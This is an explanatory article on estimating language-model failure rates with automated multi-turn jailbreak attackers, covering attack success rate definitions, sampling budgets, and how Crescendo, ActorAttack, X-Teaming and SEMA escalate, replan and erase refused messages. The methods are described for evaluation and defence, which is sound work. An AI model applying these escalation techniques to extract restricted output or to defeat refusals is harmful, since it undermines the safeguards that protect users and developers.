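# Automated multi-turn attacks as estimates of how often language models fail in conversation

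## What is a conversational failure rate, and why use automated attackers to estimate it?

Companies that offer chatbots train the underlying language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware or help with a weapon. This training works well when the whole request arrives in one message, but less well when a user spreads it over a conversation. A conversational failure rate is how often a model misbehaves when tested in conversation, and researchers often estimate it by having another program converse with the model. This is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. A successful attack on a model's refusals is called a jailbreak.

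### The basic terms

Suppose an online shoe shop has a chat assistant whose instructions contain ten discount codes (one for staff, one for students, one for a partner company and so on) and an order never to reveal any of them in chat. Before launch, the shop wants to know how well the assistant keeps the codes secret.

The target model is the language model behind the assistant. The attacker is the person or program that converses with it to get a code, such as a hired tester or a second language model instructed to do so. A goal is one thing the attacker tries to obtain, so the shop's ten codes are ten goals. A turn is one message from the attacker and the assistant's reply. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a reply gives a code away. A short program could do this by searching each reply for the code, although it would miss a code spelled backwards. The shop must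 also set a budget, say ten turns per conversation and three fresh conversations per code. If the attacker obtains six of the ten codes within that budget, its attack success rate (ASR) is 60%.

That 60% depends on the attacker, the budget and the judge as well as on the assistant. With thirty conversations per code instead of three, the same assistant would probably get a worse result.

### Why testers run whole conversations

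The assistant refuses when a customer asks outright for the staff code. Another customer chats about an order, mentions weekend shifts in the warehouse, asks how staff purchases work, and then asks what to type at the checkout. No single message looks like a demand for a secret. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same problem in more serious conversations, where a request that seems ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI therefore tests its models on long conversations in which the risk becomes clear only over time.

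In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) let experienced red teamers converse with specially hardened models for as many turns as they liked. Of the successful attacks on harmful-behaviour goals, 91.6% took more than one turn. The researchers did not have the same testers try with a single message, so the figure shows how people prefer to attack, but not how many of those successes needed more than one turn.

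*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tracked how the share of safe replies fell as conversations went on. The study gave three open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) a harmful request and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pressing for an answer. An automatic classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. The range fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. The study used only two harmful requests, and nobody checked the classifier's labels. It also continued conversations after the first unsafe reply, so some of the late failures are probably continuations of earlier ones.

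The cause of this is unsettled. *SafeMT* (2025), a study of models that handle images as well as text, offers three hypotheses: safety behaviour weakens as the conversation gets longer, a harmful request can be split into innocent-looking parts, and a run of cooperative replies sets a pattern that the model continues. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to safety training, which mainly changes the first few tokens (words or fragments of words) of a reply, in effect teaching the model to open with a refusal. If the conversation leads the model to open helpfully instead, the rest of the reply is much like that of a model without safety training.

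In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell harmful replies from benign ones by the activity they produce inside the model. When they fed the model the same harmful reply with more of the preceding conversation, the classifier classified less of the reply as harmful. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that harmful conversations became easier to tell from benign ones over successive turns, but the signal that distinguished them aligned only weakly with the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. They interpret this to mean that the model still detects the harm, but that detecting it does little to trigger a refusal. The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bullwinkel and colleagues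 measured activity during the model's reply, in only five conversations, while Husieva and Alvarez measured it at the end of the user's message.

Testers can act on the problem without knowing its cause. A range of single-message attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% against circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model to derail its own harmful output. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the same defence with an automated attacker that escalates in small steps, 54.2% of its attempts counted as successes. The attacks in the two tests had different goals, and the automatic judge's verdicts in the second test sometimes did not match the researchers' own view of success. Even so, a developer who had tested only with single messages would have badly misjudged the defence.

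### HarmBench

A real test needs a list of goals, and many published figures use the same one. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public language model to exhibit. They began with the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies and removed or altered behaviours that many people might want for legitimate reasons. Of these, 110 involve an image and 400 are text only. The text behaviours include 200 standard ones, which are short self-contained requests; 100 contextual ones, which come with a background passage; and 100 that ask for copyrighted material. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical weapons, misinformation and harassment. Researchers often use only part of the list. Li and colleagues, for example, used 240 standard and contextual behaviours and left out the copyright ones.

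Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reply exhibits the behaviour or is a clear attempt at it, so malicious code counts even if it does not run. They chose this rule to separate a model's skill from its willingness. A HarmBench score therefore describes how reliably a model refuses, not how much damage its replies could do. For everything except copyright, they judge replies with a language model that they fine-tuned for the purpose and checked against human labels.

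Their formula for the ASR on a single behaviour is simple:

ASR = (number of test prompts whose reply the judge marks as a success) / (number of test prompts)

Each test consists of a single prompt and a single reply of up to 512 tokens. The target model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always produces the same reply. Researchers who study multi-turn attacks reuse the goals, and often the judge, but add their own conversations.

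They also tend to change the unit of counting from attempts to goals. In *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, the attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test instances on which at least one attack succeeds. In the shop example, suppose the attacker holds all thirty of its conversations, and nine of them yield a code, covering six of the ten codes. The success rate is 30% by attempt and 60% by goal.

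### Two quantities with one name

The shop's owner might ask how well the assistant would hold out against a determined and skilful bargain hunter, or how many codes the shop will lose in a normal month. Either answer could be called a "failure rate".

The worst-case failure rate answers the question about the bargain hunter. For each goal g, let m(g) be the highest probability of success that any attacker could reach within a stated budget and level of access (a chat window only, for example, or the model's internals as well). With N goals, the worst-case failure rate is the average:

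W = (m(1) + m(2) + … + m(N)) / N

Suppose the best possible attacker would succeed with probability 0.9 on eight of the codes and 0.4 on the other two. Then W = (8 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.8, or 80%. Nobody can measure W directly, because "any attacker" includes attackers that nobody has built yet.

The ordinary-use failure rate is the share of real users' conversations, or of the model's replies in them, in which the model misbehaves. Say the assistant has 100,000 conversations in a month, nearly all about sizes, deliveries and returns. Fifty customers ask for a code they should not have, and five get one. The ordinary-use rate is therefore 5 in 100,000, or 0.005%. The assistant's worst-case rate for the same month is 16,000 times as high.

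The failure rate with ordinary customers and the worst-case rate can also change independently. If one of the five customers posts the winning approach on a bargain hunters' forum, the shop may lose five hundred codes the next month, even though the assistant and its worst-case rate have not changed. If the shop instead blocks the clumsy phrasing that all five used, ordinary losses fall to almost nothing, but a skilled attacker still succeeds almost as often as before.

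Figures from a deployed product show the same kind of gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on "challenging prompts", which are real user prompts that had drawn misbehaviour from earlier models. They also report results from a filtered sample of ChatGPT traffic after the release.

| Type of content | Unsafe replies to challenging prompts | Unsafe replies in real traffic |
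|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 per 100,000 (0.063%) |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 per 100,000 (0.014%) |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 per 100,000 (0.110%) |

The harassment rate in the stress test is about 330 times the rate in real use. The categories also rank differently, since violence has a higher rate than sexual content in the stress test, while sexual content is eight times as common as violence in real use. The stress test does not give a worst-case rate, because its prompts are fixed and no attacker adapts to the replies. A capable attacker could widen the gap between the test and real use.

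A tiny rate can still mean near-certain failure somewhere. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given query produces the bad behaviour when someone samples a reply to it. If the queries in a deployment have probabilities p1, p2, … pn, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

which they call the aggregate risk. If each of the shop's 100,000 conversations carried a risk of 0.005%, the chance of losing at least one code in the month would be above 99%. Jones and colleagues keep this apart from the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, and from the worst-query risk, which is the highest probability among the n queries. The worst-query risk resembles the worst-case failure rate but is a narrower thing. It covers only queries drawn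 from one given source, whereas an attacker in conversation can go looking for something that source would never produce.

Which quantity matters more depends on the harm. If a single set of weapon instructions in the wrong hands would be a disaster, it is not very reassuring that ordinary users rarely ask for them. Harassment and careless medical advice do more damage as they affect more people, so it is more useful for a developer to know how often they occur in ordinary use.

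### Why testers automate

The first reason to use automated attackers is that they cost less than people. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) introduced the idea of having one language model write test questions for another, because paying people to write them is expensive, which limits their number and variety. A classifier checked the replies and found tens of thousands of offensive ones from a single chatbot. People still wrote attacks on a large scale, and Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) released 38,961 of them. But Li and colleagues, whose own study relied on people, put the cost of human red teaming "orders of magnitude" above that of automated attacks.

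Automated attacks are also faster. Li and colleagues gave each red teamer up to 30 minutes per goal. At that limit, one attempt at each of 240 goals takes 120 hours of skilled work, and the result covers only one version of one model. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a run of 7,727 trials on 68 goals in about three hours. The platform's builders chose that example, but the difference is too large for that choice to explain.

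Automated attacks are also easier to repeat. A developer can run the same attacker, with the same goals and budget, against every new version of a model and see whether the failure rate changes. Human teams change between rounds, and their members differ in skill, as Li and colleagues acknowledge about their own team. Automated runs vary too, because language models usually pick their words partly at random, but a tester can repeat a run many times and measure the variation.

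In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that testers have to define that probability before drawing conclusions from the estimate. The definition must specify what counts as a success (which the judge only approximates), what population the goals come from, and under what conditions the attacker works. Many studies report a percentage as a measure of "safety" without fully stating this definition.

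The shop's assistant has an ASR of 60%, would lose to the best attacker 80% of the time, and has a monthly loss rate of 0.005%. In practice, the shop would know only the ASR. It can treat 60% as a lower bound on the worst-case rate if the judge counted only real successes, since the best attacker should do at least as well as this one. The ASR is harder to relate to the monthly loss rate, because the attacker pursued a code in every conversation and almost no customer does. For any automated ASR, we therefore have to ask which of these two failure rates, if either, it estimates or bounds from below.

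## How do the main automated attackers work?

What an attack success rate (ASR) measures depends on how the attacker produced its conversations. Most automated attackers repeatedly write a message, read the target model's reply and have a judge score it. After each score, they write the next message, reword the last one, start a new conversation or stop.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), reviewed 45 multi-turn attacks and wrote down a general rule for success. If s(t) is the judge's score after turn t, τ is the score that counts as a failure of the target model, and N is the largest number of turns allowed, then the attack succeeds when

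s(t) ≥ τ for at least one turn t ≤ N

An attack succeeds if the assistant gives one bad reply, no matter how many good replies came before it. For example, it succeeds if the shoe shop's assistant refuses nine times to give away the staff code and then reveals it on the tenth turn.

### The five modules

Attackers differ in so many details that it is hard to tell why one beats another. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, built a test framework that divides any multi-turn attacker into five interchangeable modules:

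- The attack strategy is the general approach, such as posing as a new employee of the shop. It can be the same for every goal, or a language model can invent one for each.
- Prompt generation turns the strategy into actual messages. An offline generator writes them all before the conversation starts, while an online generator writes each one after reading the latest reply.
- The evaluation function scores the replies, either as plain success or failure or on a scale.
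- Prompt refinement rewords a message that did not work.
- Flow control decides whether to continue, retry the same turn, restart or stop.

The evaluation function often determines both whether an attack counts as a success in the attack success rate and, through its scores, what the attacker tries next during the conversation. An attacker guided by these scores will tend to find replies that the function rates highly, including any that it wrongly counts as successes.

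Retrying with a reworded message uses another exchange with the target model but does not make the conversation longer, so Zhang and colleagues limit turns and exchanges separately.

### Crescendo

Crescendo starts with a harmless question on a subject related to the goal and escalates in small steps. Its messages build on what the target model has just written, so the attacker rarely has to name the goal. In the shoe shop example, it might ask how staff discounts usually work, then ask how this shop's scheme works, and then ask for more detail on one part of the answer.

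Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, first carried out the attack by hand and then automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the method, examples of successful conversations, and a record of GPT-4's earlier questions with summaries of the replies. When the target model refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the conversation the target sees. GPT-4 keeps a note of the refusal and tries something else, up to ten times. Each conversation lasts at most ten rounds, and the program runs ten independent conversations for each goal.

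A small experiment on Llama 2 70B suggests why building on the model's replies helps. The goal was mild (a paragraph containing a swear word) and the conversation had three messages. Russinovich and colleagues estimated the chance of compliance from the first word of the reply, since a reply that starts with "Sure" is usually an answer and one that starts with "I" is usually a refusal. The last message had a 99.9% chance of success after the other two, but only 17.3% without the first. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%. This was one example on one model, but the differences are very large.

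The original scores are out of date because the target models are several generations old. On 50 requests from AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, an average of 56.2% of conversations succeeded against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of ten conversations succeeded for 98% of the requests with GPT-4 and for all of them with Gemini Pro.

### ActorAttack

ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker by its developers, plans a route to the goal before the conversation begins. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, based it on Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, in which things as well as people count as "actors" in a network of relationships. For each goal, a language model lists actors of six types, connected with the creation, execution, distribution, reception, facilitation or regulation of the harmful thing. For the shop's staff code, the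 actors might include the manager who introduced it, the checkout page that accepts it and the handbook that explains who may use it.

The attacker chooses an actor and works out a chain of topics that leads from it to the goal. It then writes the messages by "self-talk", playing both sides of the conversation and guessing how the target model would reply. Ren and colleagues reasoned that language models tend to give similar answers because they learn from similar data.

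The program can send the resulting script unchanged or adapt it during the conversation. In the adaptive version, a judge reads every reply. If the target model does not know the answer, the attacker abandons the conversation and starts another. If the target model refuses, the attacker rewrites the message in milder terms. By default, the attacker tries three actors per goal and sends at most five messages per conversation.

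The success rate depends considerably on the type of actor. Against GPT-4o, routes through distribution actors succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for routes through regulation actors. A tester who used only regulation actors would have thought the model much safer.

### X-Teaming

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A planner writes varied plans for the goal, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the turns. An attacker plays the persona and writes each message based on the plan, the conversation so far and the latest scores.

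A verifier scores every reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). If the score stays level or rises, the conversation moves to the next step of the plan. If it falls, a prompt optimizer writes a critique of the message and revises it, up to four times. If the plan runs out before the attack succeeds, the planner extends it if turns remain.

The conversation stops when a reply scores 5 or after seven turns, and the attacker can then move on to another plan. Successful conversations took about four turns on average. Much of the search consists of trying different plans. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on multi-turn attacks, the success rate rose from 70.7% with ten plans to 97.6% with forty, and was no higher with fifty.

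### SEMA

In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write all the attacker's messages in advance. The program sends them in order regardless of the target model's replies, and the judge looks only at the final reply. The attacker can't adapt if the conversation goes badly, but a tester can have it write another script and try again.

Most of SEMA's search takes place during training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The attacker writes a group of scripts for each goal, and the program plays them against a practice target. Another model then gives each final reply three scores between 0 and 1: A for how well it matches the original goal, K for how risky it is, and D for how detailed it is. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, the reward is

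R = A × (K + D) / 2

Because A multiplies the other two scores, a detailed reply on the wrong subject earns very little. The multiplication is meant to prevent "intent drift", in which the conversation slides from the harmful goal to a harmless related topic. When Feng and colleagues removed A from the reward, the average success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded the attacker only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, so the target model refused nothing and the judge found no successes.

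Drift also affects attackers that weren't trained this way. Feng and colleagues ran ActorAttack against OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and found no refusal phrase in 91.7% of the final replies on HarmBench goals, but the HarmBench classifier counted only 14.1% as successes. Many of the conversations had presumably ended on a harmless question about the actor.

An attacker can evidently do very well without reading the target's replies. SEMA, which doesn't read them, succeeded on 79.8% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1 mini with a single attempt at each, compared with 47.8% for Crescendo, 44.7% for X-Teaming and 11.5% for ActorAttack. The comparison is somewhat unfair to X-Teaming and ActorAttack, which are designed to try several plans. X-Teaming also developed its conversations against a different model, GPT-4o.

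The table compares the four designs, with the limits that their developers used.

| Attacker | Does it adapt to replies? | How does it search? | When does a conversation stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Yes, with every message | Small steps, replacement of refused messages, repeated conversations | On success or after ten rounds |
| ActorAttack | Optionally | Scripts that start from different actors | On success, when the target model does not know the answer, or after five messages |
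| X-Teaming | Yes, with every message | Different plans, and revision of messages that lower the score | At the top score or after seven turns |
| SEMA | No | Reinforcement learning beforehand, then new scripts | At the end of the script |

### Which modules matter most

Zhang and colleagues found that changing only the budget or the judge could change how the attackers ranked, so they kept both fixed when comparing modules. They started with Crescendo and replaced one module at a time with its counterpart from X-Teaming, ActorAttack or one of two other attackers. They used GPT-4o as the target model and allowed five turns and twenty exchanges.

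Prompt generation affected attack success most. Success fell substantially whenever another generator replaced Crescendo's, while changes to refinement and flow control had more moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming had the strongest generators, and both write each message after reading the target model's last reply.

This ranking comes from a single target model. Zhang and colleagues also had to simplify the modules to make them interchangeable, limiting ActorAttack's generator to one actor and X-Teaming's to its first strategy. This put generators that rely partly on variety at a disadvantage.

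A separate experiment tested how much varying the strategy helps. X-Teaming's generator received a new strategy for each run, while Crescendo's kept the same strategy and relied on random word choice for variety. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming's rose more slowly, but their success rates were about the same after up to 15 runs.

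The conversations varied less than the strategies suggest. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar messages from different runs were in meaning. X-Teaming's opening messages varied somewhat more than Crescendo's, but the difference almost disappeared when they averaged over all turns. So a tester who lists fifty strategies has not necessarily explored more of a model's weaknesses than one who runs a single good strategy many times.

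Zhang and colleagues then combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make CrescendoX, which succeeded more often than either method alone on 19 of 21 target models. Against Qwen 3.5 Flash, CrescendoX succeeded on 65.4% of goals, compared with 28.3% for Crescendo and 23.3% for X-Teaming. But against Gemini 3 Pro, it beat Crescendo by only one goal out of 159.

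The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% and 21.4% of goals against them, and CrescendoX on 24.5% and 18.2%. X-Teaming succeeded on 3.1% and 0.6%, so the modules that CrescendoX took from it may have made CrescendoX less effective against these models. The test also prohibited restarts, which X-Teaming normally uses to try other plans, so its scores probably understate what the full system can do.

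CrescendoX rearranges the modules of the two original attackers and adds no new technique. It could reach a 65% success rate against Qwen 3.5 Flash, but a developer who had tested the model with both original attackers would have seen rates below 30%.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tested the components of ActorAttack in a similar way, with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as target models. They first varied the number of actors from one to five. The attack succeeded more often with more actors, but each added actor helped less than the one before. They then kept three actors and removed the self-talk, in which the attacker reasons its way from the actor to the goal. Success fell sharply on all three models, and they conclude that this reasoning contributes more than the variety of actors does. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that how the messages are written matters more than the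 number of different starting points.

Their experiment with X-Teaming seems at first to conflict with it. They compared three versions with the same limits on turns and retries:

| Version of X-Teaming | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 77% | 54% | 47% | 27% |
| Several plans, with a simple rule that chooses among them by score | 81% | 64% | 60% | 34% |
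| Several plans, with a language model that reads the whole history and decides | 98% | 82% | 70% | 47% |

A fixed plan does worst here, whereas Crescendo's fixed strategy did as well as a whole pool of strategies, but "fixed" means different things in the two studies. Crescendo keeps the same general approach but writes every message in response to the last reply, while the weakest version of X-Teaming carries out one plan from start to finish. On three of the four models, moving from the simple rule to the language model also helped more than moving from one plan to several. Adaptation therefore seems to help more than having many plans, although each version changed more than one thing at a time.

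SEMA complicates this conclusion because it had the highest single-attempt scores without adapting. It may not need to adapt during the conversation because, in training, it tried many scripts against a practice target and learned which kinds work.

### What the attackers sample

An adaptive attacker holds a different conversation with every target model. *AMT-X* (2026) points out that two runs of the same improvising attack can diverge arbitrarily, which makes it hard to trace a success to any one component. Comparing two versions of the shop's assistant therefore requires repeated runs. *AMT-X* proposes an attacker that moves through fixed phases, each with a stated objective, a turn limit and a rule for moving on.

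SEMA's scripts avoid this problem because the shop can send the same messages to the old assistant and the new one. The scripts also transfer well between models. Of the HarmBench scripts that succeeded against the small open-weight model Qwen2.5 3B, 88.6% also succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini. But a fixed set of scripts cannot exploit a weakness that shows only in the new assistant's replies.

All four attackers select for successful conversations, though at different stages. SEMA does so mainly in training. ActorAttack and X-Teaming abandon a line of attack that fails and try another, while Crescendo erases refused messages and continues from the last reply that was useful for the attack.

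Suppose Crescendo sends the shop's assistant eight messages. The assistant refuses five, which the program deletes, and the last of the remaining three obtains the staff code. The judge records a success, and the final transcript contains no refusals even though the assistant refused most of what the attacker asked.

This selection is appropriate for estimating the worst-case failure rate, because a determined bargain hunter would also drop what fails and build on what works. Many chat services let users edit an earlier message. When Russinovich and colleagues ran the attack by hand on a service that did not, they started a new conversation instead.

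Estimating the failure rate in ordinary use requires a different sample, because customers do not reword a question until the assistant breaks a rule or choose their opening messages by what has worked before. The attack success rate (ASR) does not measure how often a shop's customers would have conversations like the successful attacks.

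## How much does the success rate depend on the number of attempts?

Crescendo succeeded against GPT-4 in 56.2% of its conversations, and at least once on 98% of the requests. A researcher could report either figure as the attack success rate (ASR).

### What the rate estimates

When an ASR counts goals, an attacker that needs fifty attempts to achieve a goal gets the same credit as one that succeeds on the first. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester can therefore raise the ASR by allowing more attempts, without improving the attack.

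For this reason, they argue that what an ASR estimates depends on both the threat model (their term for the definition of success, the goals and the attacker's conditions) and the rule for combining several attempts at a goal into one result. Comparing two ASRs makes sense only if they estimate comparable quantities. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show which drug is better, however many patients took part.

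The rule for combining attempts can change the success rate a lot, even when the attacks are identical. Suppose the shoe shop's tester tries three approaches on all ten discount codes. One obtains codes 1 to 4, another codes 3 to 6, and the third codes 7 and 8. The best single approach has a success rate of 40%, but the three together obtain 80% of the codes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the same label, "Top-1", for both kinds of figure. The 80% is more like the worst-case failure rate, for which the attacker can choose a different approach for every goal.

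### One-shot and any-of-K rates

The one-shot rate is the chance that a single attempt at a goal succeeds. The any-of-K rate is the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds.

If the one-shot rate for a goal is p, a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

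any-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 2% and K = 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%.

For a list of goals, the any-of-K rate is the average of this expression over the goals. The average one-shot rate is not enough to work it out, because the result also depends on how much the goals differ in difficulty:

| Chance of success on each attempt | Average one-shot rate | Any-of-50 rate |
|---|---|---|
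| 2% for every goal | 2% | 63.6% |
| 4% for half the goals, 0 for the rest | 2% | 43.5% |
| 100% for one goal in fifty, 0 for the rest | 2% | 2% |

More attempts raise the success rate only for goals that the attacker sometimes reaches and sometimes misses. For a given average success rate per attempt, the any-of-K rate is highest when all goals are equally hard, so putting the average into the formula gives an upper limit.

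Real results can fall well below that limit. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The average success rate over five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so the chance must have been much lower for at least one task.

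The formula also assumes that earlier attempts do not affect later ones. This is reasonable for an attacker that starts a fresh conversation each time and keeps no record of earlier attempts, but it does not hold for one that learns from its failures, as X-Teaming does when it revises a message after a low score.

### One reply against the best of 392

In their first case study, Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the string is added after the request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation, and concluded that Generation Exploitation,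 their own method, was more effective.

For each request, however, GCG ran 500 search steps and then got a single reply from the model. Generation Exploitation collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in total, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With 392 replies, even a request that succeeds 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, for example by trying 392 of the 500 strings its search produced.

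To test whether the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. They also added higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of words more random. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose steadily as the replies became more random.

Under the formula, a higher temperature can raise the any-of-49 rate while hardly changing the average success rate. At a very low temperature, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so a request succeeds either almost always or almost never. If 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. At higher temperatures, many requests that had practically no chance of succeeding gain a small one, while others become less likely to succeed.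 These changes nearly cancel out in the average, but many more requests now succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

In their last case study, Chouldechova and colleagues tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the unaltered request. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 attempts per request but the unaltered requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

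The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most replies. Many of the 160 requests were also not clearly harmful. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break the policy the test was meant to enforce. This makes both figures poor measures of danger, but it does not explain why repetition came so close to the best jailbreak, since both methods used the same requests.

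A temperature of 2.0 is also far higher than most chat services would use. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea at 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open-weight models. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with identical wording. With one reply per request, none of their three automatic judges found any successes. With 100 replies, the strictest judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while one of the researchers read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. The most lenient judge, which only checks for refusal phrases, found at least one success for every request.

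Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. But they show that part of a jailbreak's score may come from repetition alone. To measure how much, a tester has to send the plain requests as many times as the attacker sends its messages.

### Rankings and forecasts at larger budgets

Success rates grow at different speeds as attempts are added, so an attack that does better than another with one attempt may do worse with many. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attackers on GPT-4.1 mini, with 159 HarmBench behaviours as goals. One was a language model trained to write text that makes a request more likely to succeed, and the other changed letters and capitals at random. The trained attacker did better with one attempt, but the random one had overtaken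 it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random attacker had succeeded on 92.6% of goals and the trained one on 75.2%.

Running 1,000 attempts per goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts from the first 100. The obvious method, putting each goal's observed success rate into the formula with K = 1,000 and averaging the results, was off by 12 percentage points on average, mainly because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. A goal with a 0.5% success rate per attempt has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

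Their own method assumes that the one-shot rates of the goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If U(n) is the share of goals that the attacker has not reached after n attempts, the share left after a larger number N is approximately

U(N) = U(n) × (n / N)^α

where α is a number estimated from the first n attempts. It is small when many goals have one-shot rates close to zero, and success then grows slowly. If 40% of goals remain after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000. Predictions of this kind missed the true rate by 1.7 points on average, across three attackers, two target models and two judges.

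Such forecasts may not hold for much larger numbers of attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) studied repeated random changes to a prompt, with budgets of around 10,000 attempts, and found that success does not follow a fixed power law like the one in the equation above. At large budgets, the curve depended on the few hardest prompts in a set of 400. A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 therefore has better support than one from 100 to 100,000. Feng and colleagues tested attackers whose attempts are independent single messages, so the equation may not hold for an attacker that adapts during a conversation.

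### What happens when multi-turn attackers get less

In multi-turn attacks, "one attempt" can mean one message, one conversation or one whole plan, and the original studies set very different limits on each. Zhang and colleagues measured how much these differences matter, using five attackers and 159 HarmBench behaviours. Three of the attackers were Crescendo, X-Teaming and ActorAttack (under its later name, ActorBreaker). The other two were Chain of Attack, which tracks whether the replies are getting closer to the goal, and Foot-in-the-Door, which moves in steps from a harmless request to the harmful one.

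Every conversation could last up to five turns. In the generous setting, the attackers had limits modelled on their original studies and could have at most 50 exchanges with the target model per goal. ActorBreaker could try five actors, and X-Teaming could try ten plans. In the restricted setting, each attacker had at most ten exchanges and could not restart, so ActorBreaker had one actor and X-Teaming had one plan.

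| Attacker | GPT-4o, generous | GPT-4o, restricted | GPT-5, generous | GPT-5, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 45.9% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 56.6% | 31.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 71.1% | 65.4% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 24.1% | 24.8% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 35.2% | 15.1% |

ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes on both models, and also on two Llama 3 models. X-Teaming's success rate fell by 16 to 31 percentage points, depending on the target model. Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door used their own, more lenient judges, so their scores are not comparable with those of the other three attackers, which shared a judge. On GPT-4o, X-Teaming had a higher success rate than Crescendo with the generous budget but a lower one with the restricted budget. The same was true of ActorBreaker and Crescendo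 on GPT-5.

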